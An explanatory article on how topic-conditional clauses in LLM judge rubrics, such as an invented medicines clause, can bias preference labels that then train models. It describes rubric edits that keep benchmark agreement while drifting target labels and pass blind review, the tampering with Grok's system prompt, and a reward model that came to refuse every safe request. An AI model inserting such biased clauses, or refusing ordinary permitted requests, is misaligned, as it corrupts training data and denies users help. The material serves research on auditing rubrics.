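# Topic-conditional clauses in judge rubrics and the label bias they can cause

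## What is a topic-conditional clause in a judge's rubric?

A topic-conditional clause is a sentence in a judge's rubric that applies only when the request or the response concerns certain content, such as medicines, self-harm or a criminal act. The judge is a language model that compares two responses to the same request and records which is better, and the rubric is its written instructions and criteria. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them partly on these comparisons. Human annotators once made nearly all of the comparisons, but their time is expensive, so many developers now use a judge instead.

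Rubrics for safety work often contain topic-conditional clauses, for good reasons. But a badly chosen clause can change the judge's verdicts on its own topic without changing its verdicts on other topics, and a model trained on those verdicts may pick up the change. A clause is biased if it moves the labels on its topic away from reference labels, whether or not anyone intended it to. Reference labels come from people or another source that the developers trust.

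### From the rubric to the trained model

The judge reads a request, two candidate responses and the rubric, and returns a preference label, which records one of the two responses as better. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, write this step as

$$\ell = J_\theta(x, y_1, y_2 \mid \mathcal{R})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric and $\theta$ stands for the judge's fixed parameters. An edit to $\mathcal{R}$ can therefore change a label even though nobody has touched the judge, the request or the responses. Developers run this step over many pairs (20,000 per domain in the training experiments of Ding and colleagues) and keep the labels as training data.

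The labels can reach the trained model by two routes. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Second, the designers combine the rankings where several annotators judged the same response. Third, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses score higher. A judge replaces the annotators in the first step, and the other steps can stay the same.

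Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the model on the labels themselves, so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a request $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

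where $\pi_\theta$ is now the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

If the judge's label flips, $y^+$ and $y^-$ swap, and the same formula trains the model in the opposite direction. Both routes give the model only the labels, not the rubric, and the labels don't record which sentence of the rubric produced them.

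Before developers rely on a rubric, they check it by running the judge on a benchmark, a set of comparisons that already have reference labels. They then compute agreement, the share of comparisons on which the judge's label matches the reference label. Coyne describes the corresponding checks on human annotators, which compare their labels with "gold" labels from the designers or measure how often the annotators agree with one another.

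A judge model often disagrees with human labels even when nobody has tampered with its rubric. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, matched 72.8% of the human labels on a helpfulness benchmark under a widely used general rubric. It matched 68.6% and 67.4% on two harmlessness benchmarks under a safety rubric written by people. A developer who revises a rubric will therefore usually check whether the new version does about as well as the old one, and Ding and colleagues base their acceptance test on that comparison.

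Once the rubric is accepted, the developer applies it to the target domain, the content they want labeled, where reference labels are scarce or missing. The developer has to assume that good agreement on the benchmark carries over to this content. Ding and colleagues use the term rubric-induced preference drift for cases where an edit to the rubric keeps benchmark agreement but lowers agreement on the target domain.

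### General criteria and three forms of clause

A general criterion applies to every comparison. Under the helpfulness rubric in the Qwen test, the judge weighs relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail whatever the user asked. An order of priority can also be general. Under the labeling prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), the judge picks the more harmless of two responses, whatever the topic, and considers helpfulness only if they are equally harmless.

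General criteria still matter more on some topics than on others. For example, harmlessness is rarely relevant when comparing two soup recipes. A topic-conditional clause is different because someone has specified the content that triggers it. It has two parts, a trigger and a preference. Developers put the trigger in one of three places.

The safety judge in *Two to Tango* (2026), a paper on choosing data for safe fine-tuning, uses one prompt for all requests. Under this prompt, a good response to an unsafe request refuses and may add safe, high-level guidance, while a good response to a benign request does not over-refuse. Ding and colleagues used a similar prompt to compare finished models on harmlessness. It tells the judge to prioritize safety if the instruction contains harmful content, and faithful execution of the instruction otherwise. With both prompts, the judge has to determine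 whether the condition holds. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instead uses a prompt that includes this information and grades one response at a time. The researchers fill in a field with "harmful" or "benign" according to the test set the request came from, and a refusal counts as correct if the field says "harmful" and as an error if it says "benign".

A topic condition can take the form of a separate rubric for each category of request. RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons for testing judges, is divided into 23 subsets, and Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for each in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Four of the five safety rubrics require a refusal. The fifth covers safe questions that models often refuse by mistake, and it requires the judge to penalize unnecessary refusals. No single one of these rubrics contains an "if" about refusing, because the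 condition is in the step that matches requests to rubrics. A reviewer has to compare the rubrics to see that they treat refusals in opposite ways.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark of 3,489 prompts, each with its own rubric. A rubric has four or five safety items on average. Each item names one harm that a response might cause and lists exemptions, which are behaviors that involve the same risk but that the judge must not mark as unsafe, such as a conceptual discussion or common legal knowledge. These exemptions are the narrowest kind of conditional clause, because each applies to a single prompt. The rubrics average 4,060 characters each, or about 14 million in total, which is more than any review team is likely to read.

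Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, arrange rubrics on a similar scale, from general through domain-specific to prompt-specific. They write the score of a response $y$ as a weighted sum over the criteria $c_k$:

$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

In this notation, a topic-conditional clause is a criterion whose weight is zero when the request is not about the clause's topic. Developers can use the score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning or turn it into preference labels for DPO.

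### Why sound rubrics need conditions

General criteria leave much open to interpretation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object to guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" because they leave the model to define harm. A company with a deployed product needs detailed policies on which requests the model should refuse, and in what style.

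Their method starts from two such policies. A content policy sorts requests into areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm in the experiments) and into categories within each area. A behavior policy then assigns a response type to each category:

- Hard refusal, for example when a user wants instructions for a crime. The ideal response is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help.
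- Soft refusal, which the paper also calls safe refusal, for example when a user expresses a wish to self-harm. The ideal response acknowledges the user's emotional state and declines to give methods.
- Compliance, for requests that come near a sensitive area without crossing the line, such as classifying a hateful text or summarizing a historical event.

A grader model estimates whether simple statements about a response are true, such as that it contains an apology, refuses, is judgmental, or complies. For each response type, a set of rules then ranks responses by these features. A plain refusal ranks higher where the policy calls for a hard refusal and lower where it calls for compliance, so the rule about refusals has to depend on the response type. The method adds a weighted sum of the grader's estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, so these conditions affect training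 through the reward rather than through preference labels.

In a blind evaluation, human raters found no unsafe content in 97.3% of the relevant responses from the model trained this way, and no needless refusal in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% respectively. These results show that a grader can apply conditional rules well enough to train a model that is fairly safe and rarely over-cautious. They do not isolate the value of conditional rules, because the human annotators had worked from the same policies.

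Tests that keep the same judge and change only the rubric give better evidence about the conditions themselves. With the category rubrics of Jayarao and colleagues, a Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 84.2% to 95.3% accuracy on RewardBench's safety items, and one with 1.7 billion improved from 71.6% to 84.5%. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. Part of the gain comes from the rubric telling the judge that refusal is correct, which is already much of the answer. Li and colleagues compared several ways of instructing a judge against human labels on 236 responses. Prompt-specific rubrics, which had the narrowest conditions, matched the labels on 225 responses (95.34%), compared with 206 (87.29%) for a generic safety prompt. Giving the judge the policy for the whole category did no better than the generic prompt, at 86.86%.

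Public rules for chatbots have the same mix. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) combines general principles, such as helping users reach their own decisions without steering them, with guidance for particular content. The model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy, but it should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully. These rules are for the chatbot, but a team that wanted a judge to grade responses against them would have to write the topic-specific conditions into its rubric.

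Medicine is a natural topic for a special clause. A forced choice between two answers combines several qualities into one verdict, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical safety, warns that an answer can beat a more accurate or safer one because it is polished and sounds confident. A rubric editor who has read that warning may well want to add a sentence about medical questions.

### A clause about medicines

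The following clause is invented:

> On questions about medicines, prefer the answer that refers the user to a pharmacist over one that states a dose.

Suppose a developer adds the clause to a rubric whose other criteria are accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A user wants to know how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets a healthy adult may take in a day. Response A gives the usual packet directions, which are one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. Response B says that the right amount varies from person to person and suggests asking a pharmacist. The people who supplied the reference labels chose A, which is correct and answers the question.

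Without the clause, the judge compares the two on the general criteria. Response A is accurate and to the point, while B leaves the user without a figure, so the judge records A as better and agrees with the reference. With the clause in place, the judge first has to settle whether the question concerns medicines. It does. One response states a dose and the other refers the user to a pharmacist, so the clause applies and the label becomes B. If the pair goes into DPO, the referral is now $y^+$ and the correct dose is $y^-$. (This assumes a judge that obeys the clause to the letter, which real judges may not.)

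Other comparisons come out differently under the same clause:

| Request | Response A | Response B | Reference label | Label without the clause | Label with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of paracetamol for a healthy adult | Correct packet dose | Referral to a pharmacist | A | A | B |
| Ibuprofen dose for someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Ordinary packet dose, no mention of warfarin | Referral to a pharmacist before taking any | B | A | B |
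| Whether an opened antibiotic syrup belongs in the fridge | Correct advice for the product named | Vague advice | A | A | A |
| Tire pressure for a road bicycle | Correct range | Wrong range | A | A | A |

The clause corrects a mistake in the warfarin case but introduces one in the paracetamol case. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, and a judge using general criteria might well prefer the confident answer. The clause has no effect on the syrup question, although it is about a medicine, because neither response gives a dose or a referral. The bicycle question never triggers the clause. The clause also doesn't specify how to judge a response that states the dose and recommends a pharmacist, as many good answers probably would.

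Whether the clause is biased therefore depends on the comparisons that concern medicines (the medicines slice). The clause moves labels away from the reference if most of these comparisons resemble the paracetamol question, but it could move them closer if most involve drug interactions.

It also depends on what the reference labels stand for. Coyne distinguishes annotators who only extend the designers' judgment to new cases from those who supply independent evidence and those who have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. If the labels only extend the designers' views, and the designers have since decided that their product should not state doses, then the clause is a change of policy and the labels are out of date. But if pharmacists supplied the labels as evidence of what is accurate and safe, the designers cannot dismiss the disagreement as a change of policy.

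### Who edits rubrics

Staff and contractors write and revise rubrics by hand. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 responses themselves, ran each grader prompt on them, studied the errors and changed the wording, often repeating the process several times. Software now does some of this work. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) distinguishes between models trained specifically to generate rubrics and general-purpose models that developers prompt to write or improve them.

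Many projects use both people and software to write rubrics. For Li and colleagues' benchmark, a language model condensed 204 provisions from public safety guidelines into 84 labels with detailed specifications. Safety experts corrected the specifications, and a model then used them to write a rubric for every prompt. Experts checked a sample of 252 rubrics and found 251 reasonable. This process saves a lot of labor, but an error that the experts miss in one specification can spread to every rubric under that label, an average of about 42 prompts.

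Ding and colleagues consider an editor, human or automated, who can change only the text of the rubric. This limited access is enough to add a deliberately biased clause. The medicines clause could come from someone with a commercial interest in sending customers to pharmacies. It could just as easily come from a conscientious employee worried about overdoses, or from an automated optimizer that had been given a few cases in which the stated dose was wrong. The clause would shift the labels by the same amount regardless of its source.

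Mu and colleagues report two accidents of this general kind, both with human annotators. In the first, some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. The second did more damage. Annotators were asked to collect varied responses to each request, but the instructions did not specify how often the responses to a safe request should include a refusal to be ranked low. Only a third of the data on safe requests contained such an example, and refusals were labeled good three times as often as bad. Although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, the resulting model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The team had to add low-ranked refusals to the data by hand and train again.

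## Can a reader tell a biased clause from a sound one?

A reader often cannot tell from the wording alone. Most rubrics list several criteria without ranking them, so the judge needs another rule when a response is better on one criterion and worse on another. A clause that supplies this rule for one topic fills a real gap, and it looks equally useful whether it moves the labels toward the reference or away from it. To tell the difference, a reader has to know what users ask about the topic and which answers are right, and rubrics rarely include this information.

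### Conflicts that the criteria leave open

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate the gap with a question about how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response either passes (1 point) or fails (0 points) each of them:

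| Criterion | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 | Response A | Response B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a choice of two options | 0.35 | 0.15 | pass | fail | +1 |
| Says something about cost | 0.35 | 0.15 | pass | fail | +1 |
| Commits to one recommendation | 0.15 | 0.35 | fail | pass | −1 |
| Stays within 12 words | 0.15 | 0.35 | fail | pass | −1 |

Under weighting 1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30. Under weighting 2, the scores are reversed. The rubric permits both weightings and everything between them, so a judge that names a winner has added a premise about which criteria matter more. If the judge doesn't state that premise, Pan and colleagues call the verdict a silent value completion.

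Their general version works with the differences between the two responses. Let $x_k$ be positive if A is better on criterion $k$, negative if B is better and zero if they are equal, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. Each weighting $w$ gives a utility difference, which is the weighted sum of the $x_k$. Over all permitted weightings, this difference covers the range

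$$\left[\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\,,\;\; \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\;\right]$$

The rubric supports A if the whole range lies above zero, B if the whole range lies below zero, and neither if the range includes zero. In the campus example, $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the range runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither response.

Suppose an editor adds a clause requiring the two criteria about options and cost to carry at least 55% of the weight on travel questions. The range shrinks to between +0.10 and +0.40, and A wins. If the clause instead limited those criteria to at most 45%, the range would shrink to between −0.40 and −0.10, and B would win. Either clause removes the ambiguity, so a reader who only wants a clearer rubric has as much reason to accept one as the other.

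A clause that only narrows the permitted weightings does have a limit, which Pan and colleagues prove. If A wins under every weighting in $\mathcal{W}$, it also wins under every weighting in any smaller set taken from $\mathcal{W}$. Narrowing can therefore decide an open case but can't reverse a verdict that the criteria already supported. When a new clause does reverse such a verdict, it must have done something else, such as adding a criterion or letting one consideration override the rest. (The result holds for weighted sums. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules.)

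### How judges settle these conflicts without a rule

TradeoffBench, the benchmark in the same paper, tests whether judges withhold a verdict when the criteria conflict. It uses simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, so that a program can check each response for correctness, completeness, format, concision and a required word. In one item, the task is to say whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both responses are correct, but only A includes the two required supporting facts and only B stays within the word limit.

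In the main test, Pan and colleagues gave the judges the exact result on each criterion, so the judges did not have to assess the responses themselves. The prompt told them to name a winner only if one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and it ruled out extra weights and majority votes. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, gave the right verdict in all 2,855 control cases, which had either a clear winner or an exact tie. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they wrongly named a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

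Some of these verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both orders, it always chose the one ahead on more criteria. The models had in effect applied the majority vote that the prompt forbade.

When the rule was explicit and the scores were exact, reasoning nearly removed the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But a judge can only follow a rule that someone has written. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, the model named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. When the prompt left the trade-off open, the model named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it stated no premise that would justify the choice.

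The judge's choices suggest that it fell back on counting criteria. It named a winner in 5.4% of cases where each response led on one criterion, 66.0% where one response led by two criteria to one, and 95.8% where it led by four to one. In 33 of the 52 verdicts with a clear premise, that premise was a majority or a count of criteria. The required answer format changed along with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. These artificial tasks also don't show how often conflicts arise in practice. In a smaller test on ordinary user requests, judged for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict 37 times when the trade-off was left open. It named a winner in 36 of those cases, usually with a stated reason.

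An editor who adds a clause can therefore fairly describe it as replacing a hidden rule with a written one. This also makes the clause harder for a reader to assess, because the old rubric has no written rule to compare it with. Comparing the two versions shows the added sentence but not which way the judge leaned before.

A rule that is written down can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people rated two responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. A rule that decided only when one response was at least as good on every criterion, and better on one, disagreed with the person's overall choice in 0.9% of cases. They then declared a trade-off in which each criterion had to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. This decided 756 more comparisons and disagreed with the person's choice in 3.9% of them. In a similar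 test on another collection, they inferred the permitted weights from a few of each rater's earlier choices. The newly decided cases were wrong 15.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the cases that needed no trade-off.

Nobody was trying to bias the labels in these tests. Comparisons that need a trade-off are harder to get right, and topic-conditional clauses are often written for those comparisons.

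### Two clauses about medicines

The clause about medicines in the previous section favored a referral to a pharmacist over an answer that states a dose, on every question about medicines. Assume that most users ask routine questions which the packet directions answer, so that this broad clause is biased. A sound clause written for the same worry might read:

> When a safe dose depends on facts the user has not given, such as a child's weight, prefer an answer that asks for those facts or refers the user to a pharmacist over one that states a single dose. Do not prefer it if it contains a factual error, and do not mark an answer down for also including the packet directions.

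Both clauses give the same label on the example an editor would most likely use to justify them. In it, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. One response names a single dose. The other asks how old and how heavy the child is, and suggests checking with a pharmacist. The second response is clearly better, and a judge using only general criteria might well miss that because the first sounds more direct. A reviewer will find this example convincing, but it supports the narrow clause just as well as the broad one.

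The clauses separate on the healthy adult who wants to know the daily limit. Here the broad clause turns a correct label into a wrong one, while the narrow clause doesn't apply, because the packet directions already cover healthy adults. To find the difference, a reader has to think of a case that the editor did not supply. The following questions help with that:

- Which requests trigger the clause, and does the reason for it hold for all of them? The reason for both clauses is that some doses depend on the person. That is true of every request that triggers the narrow clause, but of only some that trigger the broad one. This is a question of scope, and it is usually the easiest to answer from the text.

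- Which response gains, and would the opposite preference sound just as reasonable? Both clauses favor the referral, so their direction alone doesn't distinguish them. But for routine questions that the packet answers, a preference for the correct packet dose would sound at least as sensible as a preference for the referral. When either direction sounds reasonable, the reader needs evidence about the actual requests.

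- What can the clause outweigh? The broad clause has no limit on its strength. If the judge scores each response as a weighted sum, this amounts to a weight larger than all the others combined, and a referral that contains a false statement would beat a correct dose. The narrow clause rules that out.

- When does the clause stop applying? Under the broad clause, a judge may mark down an answer that recommends a pharmacist, simply because it also states the usual dose. The exception in the narrow clause settles the matter.

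- Did the other criteria already decide these cases? In the paracetamol question, the packet dose is at least as accurate as the referral, more relevant and more helpful, so it wins as long as every criterion has some weight. The broad clause reverses that verdict and therefore can't be a mere clarification. If the rubric had also listed caution as a criterion, the two responses would have been in conflict and the same clause would have filled a gap.

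- Which cases prompted the edit? A few conversations in which the stated dose was wrong are a good reason to investigate. They can't show that a referral is generally better, since nobody looked at conversations in which the stated dose was right. Pharmacists' labels on a random sample of medicines questions would be much stronger support.

A reader cannot answer these questions just by reading the clause carefully. The answer about scope depends on how many medicines questions are routine, which varies from one product to another. To answer the question about direction, the reader has to know the subject. A software engineer who reviews the broad clause may not know that the packet answers most questions about adult doses of paracetamol.

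The narrow clause has weaknesses too. A user who asks about ibuprofen and mentions taking warfarin has already supplied the most important fact. A literal judge might conclude that nothing is missing, not apply the clause, and prefer the answer that gives the ordinary packet dose, which would be the wrong label. A narrow trigger also doesn't guarantee that a clause is sound. A clause that made the judge prefer answers naming one brand of hay fever tablet would affect very few comparisons, but it would still be biased on nearly all of them.

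### Blind comparisons of whole rubrics

Experiments on whether people notice biased clauses would be the best evidence. The closest test comes from Ding and colleagues, who produced rubrics that kept their agreement on a benchmark but lost agreement on a target domain. To rule out the possibility that these drifted rubrics were simply badly written, they had readers compare each one with the original in a blind test.

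In the first version of the paper, a language model compared each of four drifted rubrics with its original 30 times, in random order, and preferred the drifted rubric every time. A later version used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-4.1-mini, and human judges, again with 30 evaluations per comparison. The human judges also favored the drifted rubrics.

One of the drifted rubrics lowered the Qwen judge's agreement with human labels on its target domain from 82.6% to 54.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A different rewriting method produced a rubric for the same domain that lowered agreement only to 79.8%. The first version's evaluator also preferred this second rubric to the original in all 30 runs, so its preference did not show whether a rubric had lowered agreement by 3 percentage points or 28.

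The wording of the question explains part of this. The models had to decide which rubric was "better designed", and the criteria they were given for helpfulness rubrics included clear priorities and a decision procedure that different evaluators would apply consistently. The original helpfulness rubric has neither and leaves the judge to balance the qualities it names. The drifted versions add priorities and a rule for close cases, so they do better on these criteria regardless of which responses the priorities favor.

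But the evaluator did not automatically prefer rewritten text. Ding and colleagues also generated rubrics from a set of writing guidelines, without label feedback. These won every comparison on the two helpfulness tasks, but their win rates on the two harmlessness tasks were 0.87 and 0.43. The drifted rubrics probably did look better designed, and they may have been better in some respects.

As a test of whether readers can detect bias, the comparison has several gaps:

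- The readers chose the better of two rubrics. They did not have to say whether an edit was biased, and a person can prefer a new rubric overall while objecting strongly to one sentence in it.

- Ding and colleagues describe no marking of the changes between versions. They also describe no examples from the target domain to accompany the rubrics, so a reader had little chance to think of the cases that would go wrong.

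- The drifted rubrics were complete rewrites, and much of their text applies to every request. A single topic-conditional clause in an otherwise unchanged rubric could be easier to spot because it stands out, or harder because the rest is familiar.

- Thirty evaluations of the same pair show that a model's preference is stable. They add little evidence about other rubrics, and there were only four drifted ones.

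- DeepSeek-V3 had written the drifted rubrics and may favor its own style. The verdicts from gpt-4.1-mini and the human judges make it less likely that this explains the whole result.

- Ding and colleagues do not describe the human judges, so it is unclear whether they had any experience with rubrics.

The result rules out the common safeguard of asking whether the new version of a rubric reads better than the old one. A team that approves edits this way should expect to approve drifted rubrics. Whether reviewers would do better with a different question remains open. A proper test would mix biased and sound edits, show reviewers exactly what had changed, and count false alarms as well as detections. If it counted only detections, a reviewer who rejected every clause about medicines would get a perfect score for catching the broad clause, despite wrongly rejecting the narrow one.

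*RIFT*, a classification of other rubric flaws, defines eight failure modes. Independent annotators who applied them agreed on 87% of pairs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement). These results suggest that people can apply a list of named flaws fairly consistently, so a checklist for topic-conditional clauses might also work. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. For example, two reviewers who both assume that referring people to a pharmacist is always the safer choice will misjudge the broad clause in the same way.

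### The unauthorized change to Grok in May 2025

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a limited real-world comparison, because it involved a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message) rather than a judge's rubric. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok, the company's chatbot on X, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process.

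Users noticed within hours because Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a wrestling match, a baseball player's earnings and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. They could see that something was wrong without reading the prompt or knowing anything about South Africa.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began to publish the prompts. The published files would not have helped anyone find the edit afterward. They contained mostly technical instructions and no evidence of influence on content, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported.

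An earlier change to Grok, in February 2025, was closer to a topic-conditional clause. An employee had added an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to an xAI cofounder's posts, quoted in Fortune (2025), the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. The instruction applied to one subject, so questions about baseball would not have exposed it. X users pointed it out because they could read Grok's system prompts, and xAI then reversed it.

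Making an instruction public does not always settle whether it is biased. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, this time telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users accused the company of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). An instruction like this could correct a bias in the sources or introduce one, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

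A biased clause in a judge's rubric would probably be harder to notice than any of these changes. If the judge applies the trigger correctly, a clause about medicines doesn't change any labels on bicycle tires, so reviewers who look at other topics will see nothing unusual. The labels go into a training set, which users don't see. Many companies also keep their rubrics internal, so only the few employees who read the clause or check the medicines labels can detect the bias.

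## Do judge models follow a single narrow clause?

Judge models sometimes follow a single narrow clause. How often they do depends on the judge, the format of the rubric and probably the direction of the clause. The most direct test would be to add one topic-conditional clause to a judge's rubric and count how many preference labels change on that topic. The closest published experiment instead added a sentence to a hate-speech policy, and most of the other evidence comes from tests of single criteria or whole rubrics.

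The broad clause about medicines, which favors a referral to a pharmacist over a stated dose, shows what the judge has to do. The judge must recognize that the request concerns medicines. It must then apply the clause, which means working out that the referral is the response the clause favors. Finally, it must let that preference decide the verdict, even if other criteria favor the dose. For comparisons where a perfectly obedient judge would change its label, the chance that a real judge does so is

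$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{recognize}) \times P(\text{apply} \mid \text{recognize}) \times P(\text{decide} \mid \text{apply})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 95%, 90% and 60%. The label then changes in only about 51% of such comparisons, but every change favors the referral, so the changes don't cancel out as random errors might.

### Recognizing the topic

Models handle simple, clearly stated conditions well. *Test, then Route* (2026) traced how language models carry out if-then rules in a prompt and found that the models first test the condition, then choose the matching answer. In one version of the task, Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, was right 96.4% of the time.

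Errors are more likely under realistic conditions. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests whether models answering users notice when a documented professional exception replaces a default rule. The models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked one whose conditions had not been met in 1.3%. Both rates are low, but these models were writing responses rather than judging them.

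Many clauses also have an unclear scope. The medicines clause doesn't specify whether a vitamin supplement, a herbal tea or a tablet for a dog counts as a medicine. A judge that counts all of these applies the clause to requests its writer may never have considered. A judge could also miss a relevant request, such as a user asking how many "of the pink ones" to take for an upset stomach.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models applied a coding rule too broadly. Both models produced the expected result when given only a rule about preserving a numeric type, but not when given all twelve of the experiment's prose rules, because they extended a rule about invalid input to cases that the type rule should have governed. Removing the invalid-input rule restored the expected result in nine of nine attempts, while removing an unrelated rule never did.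 Both rules were sensible, and neither mentioned the other. A clause in a judge's rubric could displace a neighboring criterion in the same way, although this experiment did not involve judges.

Some developers try to prevent such errors by checking scope separately. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) shows a model a rule's condition but hides the action, so the model cannot select the rule just because the action looks useful. The model must answer "no" if the condition is ambiguous. For the medicines clause, this would probably reduce spread but cause more missed requests, such as the one about the pink tablets. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the rubric itself. Three models vote on whether each criterion has a clearly bounded scope, and a repair step can add a condition that limits when the criterion applies.

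### Applying the clause

A judge can recognize the topic and still misread what the clause requires. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by reversing criteria. They sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A language model, Mistral-7B, rewrote a criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The conversation and response stayed the same, so a judge that followed the criterion should have changed its verdict from "satisfied" to "violated" or the other way round.

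Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open-weight model used as the judge, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for responses written by LLaMA.

| Judge's verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Responses by Gemma | Responses by LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Satisfied both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Violated both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

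In nearly all the failures, the judge recorded a violation both times, possibly because judges are often strict about whether a response has met a criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts had found a violation, but were stricter than the experts about what satisfied a criterion.

The design may also count some correct verdicts as failures. Suppose the original criterion requires advice to see a doctor within a week, and the reversed one requires advice against it. A response that doesn't mention a doctor violates both, so the judge would be right to keep the same verdict. Bagaria and colleagues don't report how many responses were of this kind. The 16.8% is therefore weaker evidence that judges don't follow the criteria than it first appears, though this is an inference from the design.

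Their companion experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge was right about both responses 37.7% of the time, was wrong about both 17.8% of the time, and gave both the same verdict 44.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about both in 25% of pairs. Mistral-7B may have written some of the responses badly, but this judge seems to have had trouble applying criteria whether or not they were reversed.

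Newer judges do much better. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 items, each with one output and one criterion to check. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on violated ones, so a guessing judge scores 50%. On research reports, Llama-3.1-8B, which is close in size and age to the HealthBench judge, scored 51.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model, scored 88.1%, and Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 94.7%. Records of coding agents at work were harder to judge, and the best score was 89.4%, by GPT-5.4.

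The test left out ambiguous criteria and criteria that combined several independent conditions, so it may overstate how well these models would handle a vague clause. The judges also made different kinds of errors. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions, or conditions that had not been triggered, as requirements. Under the medicines clause, a judge that made this error might penalize an answer about bandages for not mentioning a pharmacist. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

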